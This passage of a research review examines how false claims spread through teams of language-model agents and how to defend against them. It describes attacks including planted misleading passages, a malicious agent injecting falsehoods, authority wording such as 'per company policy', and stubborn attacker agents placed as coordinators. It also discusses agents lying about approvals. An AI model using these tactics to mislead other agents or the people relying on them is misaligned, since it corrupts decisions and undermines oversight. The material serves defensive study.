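In the main test, three agents discussed each question for up to five turns, and zero to three of them were given the false passage. They then either voted or adopted the last speaker's answer, a method the researchers call consensus. For comparison, the same model answered each question three times separately, with the same number of answers exposed to the passage, and the majority answer counted. This is a fair baseline because two agents that never saw the passage can outvote the third without any discussion.

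| Agents with the false passage | Discussion compared with separate votes |
|---|---|
| None | About the same in nearly all cases |
| One of three | Never significantly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on ethics questions when agents voted |
| Two or three of three | Up to 24 points better with voting and 29 with consensus, but 7 points worse for Llama on fill-in-the-blank questions |

Discussion therefore helped only when most of the agents were misled, and even then it only partly offset the harm. Teams in which every agent had the false passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen it. Discussion also used more tokens (words or parts of words), with 10,000 to 50,000 per question compared with 900 to 4,800 for separate votes.

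The gains for misled majorities probably arose because the misleading passage did not always work. A misled agent gave the intended wrong answer in the first turn of only 30–64% of discussions. Even when all three agents had the passage, one of them often had the right answer and could argue for it.

Agents that disagreed with a misled agent adopted its answer no more often than agents that disagreed with an honest one. Misled agents had more influence because they disagreed more often, and because of when they spoke. Agents that disagreed with a misled agent adopted its answer 24–62% of the time when it spoke last, but at most 17% of the time when it spoke first. Part of this gap may be a selection effect, since agents that spoke after the misled one had already seen its answer and rejected it once.

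True information also spread. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25–28% of the loss from giving false passages to all three. This difference was smaller on factual questions, where GLM-4.7 showed none.

### A one-sentence warning

Becker and colleagues also warned every agent that "any extra information provided to participants may be unreliable or incorrect" and told agents to check such information against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. When only one agent had it, the warning helped in fewer cases, by 6 to 10 points. When the passage was true or absent, the warning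 made no significant difference to teams that voted.

A separate verifier agent was less useful. It listed unsupported claims before the vote but never raised accuracy. On ethics questions, it lowered two of the models' scores by 7 or 8 points. The agents had already stated their answers by the time it reported.

The warning worked better than the one in Berdoz and colleagues' number game, where mentioning possible malicious agents made agents agree less often. But agents in the MINT tests often knew enough to check the passage. B knows only what A tells it about Alice's decision, so the same warning might have no effect on B, or might make it doubt true approvals as much as false ones.

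The discussions also used only passages that two models had confirmed as misleading. On the two-choice questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage as the others, so ordinary false documents would probably do less harm.

### One liar among agents with partial information

In many teams, no agent has all the facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split 1,044 news articles into short facts and marked the ones that mattered for a yes-or-no question about each story. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting opinion. After each of three rounds of discussion, GPT-5 checked which facts still appeared in at least one agent's message.

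Many facts disappeared even when no agent lied. When GPT-4.1 agents could all read each other's messages, 32% of the important facts remained after the third round. When each agent rewrote its own message three times without reading the others, about 81% remained. With all messages shared, Gemini 3 teams kept 65% and Qwen 3.5 teams kept 72%. GPT-4.1 may have kept fewer partly because it tends to write shorter summaries.

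Losing facts can change the conclusion. In a separate test on moral questions, discussion led to the wrong verdict in 19.2% of cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full account.

Wan and colleagues then added a malicious agent. GPT-5 wrote a plausible falsehood based on each article, and the malicious agent received it as evidence, along with an opinion opposite to everyone else's. The other GPT-4.1 agents had true but partial information. The falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the teams' final outputs, and 37.4% of the honest agents repeated it in their own conclusions. When it entered the discussion early, it was absent from the final output in only 12.6% of cases. GPT-5 did the scoring and counted paraphrases, implications and partial statements, so some of the repetitions counted may be weak.

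With the malicious agent present, 19.3% of the important facts survived. Wan and colleagues compare this with 46.5% without it, but their main results give 46.5% for a different dataset, one of ethical dilemmas. This test used news articles, for which the main results give 32.2%. The malicious agent therefore probably reduced the share of surviving facts by about 13 percentage points, rather than the 27 their comparison implies.

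GPT-4.1 identified every falsehood when it had the full article and an instruction to check for misinformation. This suggests that the team could have caught them if it had pooled its facts. But the instruction may have helped as much as the article. Kawada and Kellis found that models solving a problem often adopt an answer that they reject when asked to check it. Wan and colleagues also don't report how often GPT-4.1 flagged true posts as false, and a model that called every post false would have scored 100% too.

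A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for a team of three GPT versions. Most of this gain seems to come from including models that lose fewer facts rather than from mixing models, since teams using only GPT-4.1, only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 kept 56% on average.

### How an error spreads through a workflow

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked a single error through teams of agents that produce something together, such as a piece of software. They built teams with six popular frameworks and gave the first agent an outdated notice about where to find some data. By the end, every agent had adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and 89% had in the sixth, even though the teams included reviewers. The notice was in the first agent's system instructions, which agents are trained to obey, so the test measured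 how an error spreads once it is inside a team.

Whether a false claim in an ordinary message reached the final product depended heavily on its wording. A bare claim usually got through in few or no runs, though in one setting it got through in 47%. When the attacker added a phrase such as "per company policy", the claim got through in 85–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI. "Alice approved refunds up to $200" sounds authoritative in the same way.

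Xie and colleagues model the spread as a contagion. If *k* colleagues have already adopted the error, and each has a chance β of passing it on in a round, then

```
chance of adopting = 1 − (1 − β)^k
```

In a test with a harmless codeword, β was about 0.37 for five agents that all read each other's messages. At that rate, an agent would have a 37% chance of adopting the codeword after reading it from one colleague, 60% after reading it from two and 84% after reading it from four. Each repetition counts as a new chance to persuade, even though all the copies come from one source.

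In the model, an error grows at first only if βρ is greater than δ. δ is the rate at which agents drop the error, and ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom, measures how strongly the team is connected. For the five agents, ρ is 4, so βρ is 1.48, far above the fitted δ of 0.025. The rule is a poor guide for a one-way chain, where ρ is 0. It predicts no growth, but the codeword reached about 92% of the agents by passing down the line.

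To stop errors, Xie and colleagues built software that records how claims descend from one another, in what they call a lineage graph:

1. A language model splits each message into single claims.
2. The software compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from them, blocks claims that contradict them and marks the rest as uncertain.
3. Depending on the mode, it forwards uncertain claims with a label, checks those from central agents, or checks them all. The checks use a knowledge base and another model.
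4. It returns blocked claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a corrected message.

The graph also records each claim's source and time. B could use such a record to see that three reports of Alice's approval all came from one message by A.

The researchers tested the software on three of the frameworks, averaging over plain and disguised attacks:

| Method | Final products free of the error | Tokens per usable, error-free product |
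|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Lineage graph, uncertain claims labelled | 89% | 21,227 |
| Lineage graph, central agents' uncertain claims checked | 93% | 30,844 |
| Lineage graph, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 57,610 |

The paper's abstract reports protection in "at least 89% of runs", but 89% is the average for the mode that uses the fewest resources, and that mode's worst single setting was 58%. With screening but no blocking, only 3% of final products were free of the error, about the same as with no defence. The software's checks also depend on its knowledge base, so a false approval would remain "uncertain" unless the knowledge base included Alice's decisions.

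### An agent that never changes its mind

An attacker may need only to keep arguing. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), the researcher Samira Abedini describes a network of agents from different companies, where one company sets up its agent to keep arguing for the result the company wants. The agent uses only ordinary messages and doesn't break into any system.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human groups. Each agent's belief is a number between 0 and 1, and in each round

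```
new belief = γ × starting belief
           + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × neighbours' average]
```

where γ is the agent's attachment to its starting belief and α its reluctance to change its current one. If the honest agents have no attachment to their starting beliefs (γ = 0) and one attacker never moves, every honest agent connected to it eventually adopts the attacker's belief. If γ is above 0, they settle somewhere in between.

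For example, let γ be 0.2 and α be 0.5, and suppose the attacker is a coordinator through which all messages pass. It consistently reports a belief of 1 that Alice approved the refund. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.1 ends at 0.7. In a team of six with these values, the attacker's view has a weight of 67% in the honest agents' average final belief. That weight falls to 29% if everyone talks to everyone, and to 15% if the attacker is an ordinary member that can reach the others only through an honest coordinator.

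Experiments with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, produced the same order. Teams of six agents discussed common-sense questions and the choice of software tools for ten rounds, while one agent, the attacker, defended a wrong answer. On average, the attacker turned 65% of honest agents from a right answer to a wrong one when it was the coordinator, 33% when all the agents talked to each other, and 24% when it was an ordinary member. The researchers counted only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker, so these figures can show only harm.

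The model suggests three protections: more honest agents, more stubborn honest agents, and less trust in suspect agents. Stubbornness makes agreement harder, but it can also help. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that agents that changed their views easily could turn small distortions into a confident but wrong consensus, and that attachment to their starting views reduced this effect. However, when Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents kept disagreeing but still lost nearly as many facts as they did without that instruction.

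Abedini and colleagues have the system's owner test agents on questions with known answers and give less weight to agents that do badly. An attacker that recognised the test questions could answer them correctly and lie about everything else. Agents can also check each other's claims, but Microsoft found that an attacker could take over this process in a network and make it reinforce falsehoods.

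### Evidence, numbers and speaking order

These results are consistent if the effect of discussion depends on who held evidence against the false claim. In the MINT tests, the models often knew the right answer, so discussion could bring it out. In the news discussions, the refutation was divided among several agents, and much of it was lost before any agent put it together. If only A spoke to Alice, no other agent has evidence about her decision, and more discussion mainly gives agents more chances to repeat A's claim. If agent C has a message in which Alice refused, discussion can help, but C should pass on the message itself because summaries lose details.

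Whether discussion helps also depends on how many agents are misled. With one misled agent in three, separate votes were at least as good as discussion and used much less computation. Honest majorities also won mainly by outvoting the misled agents. In MINT discussions among five agents, only 10–36% of the misled agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. When most agents were misled, discussion was often better than separate votes. A designer rarely knows whether most agents are misled, but can have every agent record an answer before the discussion starts. If the answers later converge, the owner can check whether new evidence or repetition changed them.

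Finally, a team should not give the last word to an agent that may be misled or have a stake in the result. When one of three agents had the false passage, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on the ethics questions for every model. The gap came mainly from discussions where the misled agent spoke last. A coordinator has an advantage similar to the last speaker's in every round, because the other agents hear only from it.

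### An experiment on frontier models

All of these experiments used models weaker than today's best, which may resist false claims better or may argue for them more convincingly. A useful experiment would give teams of five current frontier models two kinds of claim: general facts that a model can check from its own knowledge, and events that only some agents observed, such as an approval or a test run. For the events, software logs would provide the truth. The researchers would vary these conditions separately:

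- how many agents receive the false claim, from none to all five
- whether no agent, one agent or several hold evidence against it
- whether a misled agent speaks first, speaks last or coordinates the team
- whether the agents run on one model or several
- whether they receive the one-sentence warning

Each discussion would need a matching set of separate votes with the same exposure, and a second set with enough extra votes to match the discussion's cost. The researchers should also count true claims that the agents wrongly reject, because otherwise a warning that makes agents reject everything would look like a success. With about 1,400 questions per condition, they could measure a difference in accuracy to within roughly three percentage points. The MINT discussions used 98 to 183 questions per task, so each accuracy figure had a margin of error of 7 to 10 points.

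The most informative condition would give one agent the true record of an event and the others a false report. If that agent usually persuades the others, discussion is worthwhile whenever an agent may have seen the event. If the others usually outvote it or leave its evidence out of their summaries, the team should send the record directly to whoever makes the decision.

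## Which claims can anyone other than the sender confirm?

A team can send the true record of an event to the decision-maker only if somebody made such a record. Alice's answer to a refund request can leave one, but A's opinion of the customer cannot. Suppose order 81 was for three lamps that arrived broken. A's messages about it could contain seven kinds of claim, each with a different best check:

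| Kind of claim | Example | Strongest check available |
|---|---|---|
| Past event | "Alice approved this refund at 10:02" | A record that Alice, or a system outside A's control, signed at the time |
| Present state | "The shop can still refund $120 on this order" | B's own database query at the moment of payment |
| Absence of an event | "Nobody has refunded this order" | A complete ledger through which every refund must pass |
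| Calculation | "Three lamps at $40 cost $120" | Doing the calculation again |
| Summary of a source | "The customer's email says the lamps arrived broken" | Reading the email on the mail server |
| Judgement or forecast | "This customer will not ask for another refund" | A second opinion now, and a comparison with the outcome later |
| The sender's own beliefs or intentions | "I believe the customer" | None, though A's other messages and actions may contradict it |

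A can often choose whether to make a claim that others can confirm. The warehouse can confirm "The customer returned the lamps", but "I believe the customer returned the lamps" only reports A's belief, and it may be true even if the lamps never arrived. A shop that wants checkable requests should therefore set their wording in advance and give no weight to "I believe".

### Where each check stops

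All four of PCM's claim types concern past events. Ghosh lists current states, absences and the agent's intentions among the things the protocol does not guarantee.

A claim about the present can be true when A sends it but false by the time B pays. Even the result of B's own query can go out of date if another agent refunds the order a second later. Databases solve this with a *transaction*, which reads the balance and records the payment as one step, so that no other program can change the balance in between. B doesn't need A's claim because the transaction reads the balance directly.

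Confirming that something did not happen is harder, because A can leave out the record of an earlier refund. If B can read every entry in a 500-entry log, B can check that the log contains no refund for order 81. But someone may have paid the customer through another system, and Figuera's receipts leave the same gap. The shop can close it by making its payment software block any refund that is not in the log.

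Checking a calculation is sometimes much easier than doing it. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but multiplying 89 by 97 confirms them immediately. The check covers only the arithmetic, though, not the inputs. Three lamps at $40 each come to $120 even if the customer bought only two.

When A summarizes a customer's email, B can easily search the email for the words that A quotes. But the customer may have written "the lamps arrived broken, but the replacements are fine", and to find what A left out, B would have to read the whole email, after which it would no longer need the summary.

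A single outcome cannot show that a forecast of "70% likely" was wrong. After 100 such forecasts, about 70 should have come true, so B can gradually learn how far to trust A's forecasts, though this doesn't help with the first refund.

### Honesty defined by belief

In the 1990s, researchers tried to standardise what agents' messages meant as well as how they were written. The best-known attempt came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a non-profit association registered in Geneva. In its standard, FIPA (2002) defines a message type called "inform", with which agent *i* tells agent *j* that φ is true. Writing B for "believes", the definition is roughly:

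```
condition for sending   B_i(φ), and not B_i(j already has a view on φ)
intended effect         B_j(φ)
```

The sender must believe the claim and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The receiver may conclude that the sender believes the claim. Under the standard, whether the receiver should also believe the claim depends on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability". According to a footnote to a related message type, "confirm", an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but such cases are out of scope.

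By this definition, a faulty agent can send a false message and still follow the standard. If A misread Alice's reply and "believes" that Alice approved, its message is a proper "inform". A malicious agent would break the standard, but B would have no way to notice.

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge made a more basic objection in 1998 and again in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999). He asked how anyone could test whether a program follows such a standard. Testing the format is trivial, but testing the meaning requires finding out what the program believes, and nobody knew how to attribute the kind of beliefs used in FIPA's standard to an arbitrary program.

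Wooldridge replaced belief with a definition of knowledge that refers only to a program's states. An agent knows φ if φ is true at every moment when the program is in the same state as now. An agent may send "inform φ" only if it knows φ. One example program sets *x* to 5, adds 1 until *x* exceeds 6, and then informs another agent that *x* is greater than 6. Anyone who reads the program can prove that the message will be true.

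This standard is stricter than FIPA's because an agent cannot know something false, so the standard also rules out honest mistakes. But the proof requires the sender's program, which A's owner may refuse to share. The proof is also easy only because *x* is a variable in that program. To prove that A knows what Alice decided, B's owner would need a model of Alice, the email system and everything else between Alice and A. If A is a language model, its program includes billions of learned numbers, and nobody can currently derive such a proof from them.

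Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, doubted that even full details of an agent's construction would settle what it believes. Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. Borrowing from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh gave "inform" three parts. When A tells B that Alice approved the refund, A commits itself to these statements:

- Alice did approve it.
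- A believes that Alice approved it.
- A was in a position to know.

B can challenge the first statement by asking Alice. It can partly test the third by finding out whether A had access to the channel where Alice answers. B still has no way to test the second, and Singh accepts that agents in open systems cannot reliably check one another's sincerity.

Singh compares messages with bids at an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder intended. Similarly, a false report of approval breaks A's commitment whether A lied or made a mistake. An observer can list the commitments that agents make and test whether they keep them, without seeing anyone's program. A further commitment can set the remedy for a broken one, for example that A's owner repays the $120. This works better than FIPA's definition for agents with different owners because they can settle a broken commitment,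 but somebody still has to find out whether Alice approved.

### The oracle problem

Blockchain developers have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade, often with large sums at stake. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and a *smart contract* is a program that runs on it. A smart contract can read only data already on the blockchain, so one that lends money against a cryptocurrency needs an outside service, called an *oracle*, to supply the price.

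*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls an oracle authentic if it passes on data from the stated source without altering it or misrepresenting its origin. A contract can check the oracle's signature on a price, but not whether the price is right. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) notes that a cryptographic proof of unaltered delivery also cannot show that the data is right. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) gives two examples, a broken sensor and a purchase whose shipment the blockchain cannot observe, and adds that other digital systems have the same difficulty.

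In July 2026, an attacker stole $23.75 million from the trading platform Ostium. According to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026), the attacker broke into the systems that supplied prices, disguised false price reports as valid ones, and quickly opened and closed large positions at an artificial profit.

A common defence is to have several servers fetch the price separately and to combine their answers, dropping any that look abnormal. This helps against one broken or dishonest server, but not if the servers collude, if one operator runs many of them under different names, or if they copy one another. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025) calls it "freeloading" when a server repeats what others have reported without checking it.

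How the answers are combined also matters. In September 2026, an attacker borrowed about $3.5 million from Nostra, a lending service, against tokens worth roughly $421 by one estimate. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reports that the attacker had set up a small market with a rigged price, and that the oracle blended this price with a clean one instead of rejecting them because they were too far apart. The blended price was about 8,306 times the token's real value. Taking the median would not have helped, because the median of two numbers is their average, and trimming extreme values requires at least three quotes.

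Some oracles use trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that runs a program the computer's owner cannot alter and signs the output. The signature can show that a known program fetched the price from a particular website, but not that the website's price was correct. For the refund, such hardware could run the tests on A's own machine and sign the result, so B would have to trust the chip's maker rather than A's owner.

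A contract can also cause harm by working as designed. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) describes an oracle that briefly supplied wrong prices to the lending service Vesu, whose contracts liquidated 47 borrowers' positions, affecting about $3 million of collateral. Vesu said the contracts themselves were not faulty.

Caldarelli considers whether AI could solve the oracle problem by spotting anomalies or scoring sources, and concludes that it can filter data but still depends on inputs it cannot verify. Diplomas are easier to confirm. If MIT signs its diplomas, anyone can recognise a forgery, and few people worry that MIT would sign a false one. Approvals are easier still. When Alice signs "I approve a refund of $120 on order 81", her signature can itself be the approval under the shop's rules, just as raising a hand at an auction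 is a bid. A signature cannot make a price correct in this way, so a shop should turn as many claims as it can into decisions that a named person or system signs.

### What an unverifiable message can convey

If B has no witness, A's message may still carry information, and how much depends on how closely their interests align. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in 1982 for *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify.

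Suppose the fair refund for a damaged item is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and only A knows the amount. B wants to pay exactly the fair refund, but A works for the customer and wants B to pay $10 more. Each agent's loss grows with the square of the difference between the payment and its own target.

A cannot credibly report exact amounts. If B believed them, A would add $10 to each, and if B subtracted $10, A would add $20. But A can credibly send one of two vague messages, "small" for fair amounts below $30 and "large" for the rest. B then pays the average for each range, $15 or $65. When the fair amount is $30, A wants $40, which is $25 away from both payments, so A has no reason to prefer either message. A prefers "small" below $30 and "large" above it, so it reports the range truthfully, though B learns only the range.

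With this conflict, at most two ranges can work. If A wanted $25 or more above the fair amount, even two would fail, and B's best choice would be to ignore A and always pay $50. If A and B wanted the same payment, A could report the exact amount and B could believe it.

The false approval is an extreme case. If A gains from every refund, whether or not Alice approved it, A will always report an approval, and B learns nothing from the report. The theory assumes a sender that pursues its interests skilfully. Many language models sometimes tell the truth even when they would gain by lying, so real messages may carry more information than the theory predicts, but a shop that relies on this is trusting the other company's choice of model.

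### What silence conveys

The outcome changes if A can prove its claim but can also stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that senders then tend to disclose the facts, because receivers take silence as bad news.

Suppose agents sell software that passes 70, 80, 90 or 100 of a shop's 100 tests, each equally often. An agent can show an attested record of its result or show nothing, but cannot forge a record. The shop pays $1 for each test it expects the software to pass:

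1. If every agent stayed silent, the shop would pay the average, $85. The agents with 90 and 100 would do better by showing their records.
2. The shop would then know that a silent agent had 70 or 80, and would pay $75. The agent with 80 would now show its record.
3. Only the agent with 70 would have a reason to stay silent, so the shop would pay $70 for silence.

The shop learns every result without requiring anyone to disclose it. B can reason the same way about approvals. If Alice's approvals always leave a record that A can easily attach, a request without one probably wasn't approved.

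The argument fails if some honest agents have no record. Suppose half of the agents at each quality level never had an attested test run, and the shop cannot tell which. Agents with records of 70 or 80 can stay silent and pass for agents without records. The average quality of the silent agents is about 81.7, so a silent agent earns about $81.70, and an agent with a record of 80 has no reason to disclose it. This is the situation today, when few agents can produce attested records. As more agents can produce them, silence from the others becomes more suspicious.

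An agent may also withhold a record because showing it costs money. If disclosure cost $6, the agent with 80 would keep only $74, less than the $75 it could get by staying silent with the agent that has 70. An agent may also have a good reason to keep a record private, such as protecting a customer's medical details. Privacy-preserving oracles could weaken that reason, because they can relay one fact from a private document, such as a bank statement, without exposing the rest.

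Disclosure also fails when A can choose which of several records to show, as with PCM's outdated test results. B would treat a missing result as bad news only if it knew a later run existed.

Finally, the receiver has to draw the inference. When language-model agents accept bare claims, as many did in the runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, senders have no reason to attach anything. B's owner can instead have ordinary software draw the inference, for example with PCM's strict mode.

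### Spot checks

B may be able to confirm a claim but not want to interrupt Alice every time. It can then check a random sample and penalise the lies it finds. Let *p* be the chance of a check, *g* what A gains from an undetected lie, and *F* the penalty. A liar who is caught gains nothing and pays *F*:

```
expected gain from a lie = (1 − p) × g − p × F
a lie does not pay if    F > g × (1 − p)/p
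```

With a 10% chance of a check and a gain of $100, a lie brings 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × *F*, or 90 − 0.1*F*. The penalty must therefore exceed $900. The required penalty rises quickly as checks become rarer:

| Chance that a check exposes the lie | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $100 |
| 10% | $900 |
| 5% | $1,900 |
| 1% | $9,900 |
| 0% | No penalty is large enough |

The table uses the chance that B exposes the lie, which requires both checking the claim and finding a usable record. If B checks 10% of claims but finds a usable record only half the time, the relevant row is 5%. Claims about A's beliefs or intentions belong in the last row. B must also pick which claims to check at random, since an agent that can predict the checks will lie when it expects none.

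A large penalty can also hurt honest agents. If checks wrongly fail one honest claim in 100, an honest agent loses an average of 0.1 × 0.01 × $900, or 90 cents, per claim. B also has to be able to collect the penalty, and a company can abandon an agent's identity and create another, so B may want a deposit in advance. Some oracle networks already take deposits. Caldarelli describes a proposal from one called Supra, in which AI agents supply data, lock up collateral, and gain or lose according to their performance.

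Penalties do not deter a faulty agent, because it doesn't decide to send false messages. They also do not deter an attacker who has hijacked A, because A's owner pays the $900. But penalties can give that owner a reason to buy a better model or protect the agent from injected text. Spot checks also measure a faulty agent's error rate. If B checks 100 random claims and finds none false, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3%.

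### How many harmful claims have a witness

Someone who favours attached evidence can reply that claims that can't be checked matter little in practice. A payments agent acts on approvals, deliveries, test results and balances, most of which leave records, and rarely on another agent's beliefs. Many of the false claims that Shekkizhar and colleagues found, including the unfiled approval and the seller's claim about the postcode, were about things that leave records.

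This evidence reasonably supports the reply, but the sample is biased towards it. The researchers relied on logs, so they were most likely to find the false claims that logs could expose. Ghosh's benchmark likewise tests the kinds of claim that PCM can express. A bad forecast or a slanted judgement might do as much damage without appearing in either count. B may also lack access to a record that exists, as with the stock figures that the tent merchant's agent refused to share.

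Companies that run agents could test the reply on real traffic by drawing a random sample of claims that receivers acted on. Reviewers could label each claim with its kind, the money or other interests at stake, whether a witness existed, and whether the receiver could have consulted that witness before acting. Two reviewers should label each claim separately, because the line between a judgement and a report of an event is often unclear. If one claim in 100 is false, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 false claims, enough to estimate the confirmable share to within about 10 percentage points.

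This sample would miss false claims that nobody can confirm, since the reviewers couldn't label them false. A second sample should start from losses, such as disputed payments, withdrawn software and security incidents, and trace each one to the message that caused it. Both samples should weight claims by the harm they did, because a hundred small false refunds may matter less than one bad forecast. If most of the harm came from claims that the receiver could have checked with a witness, developers should focus on records and checks. If most of it came from judgements, or from facts that only the other company could see, they would need to rely more on limits and penalties.
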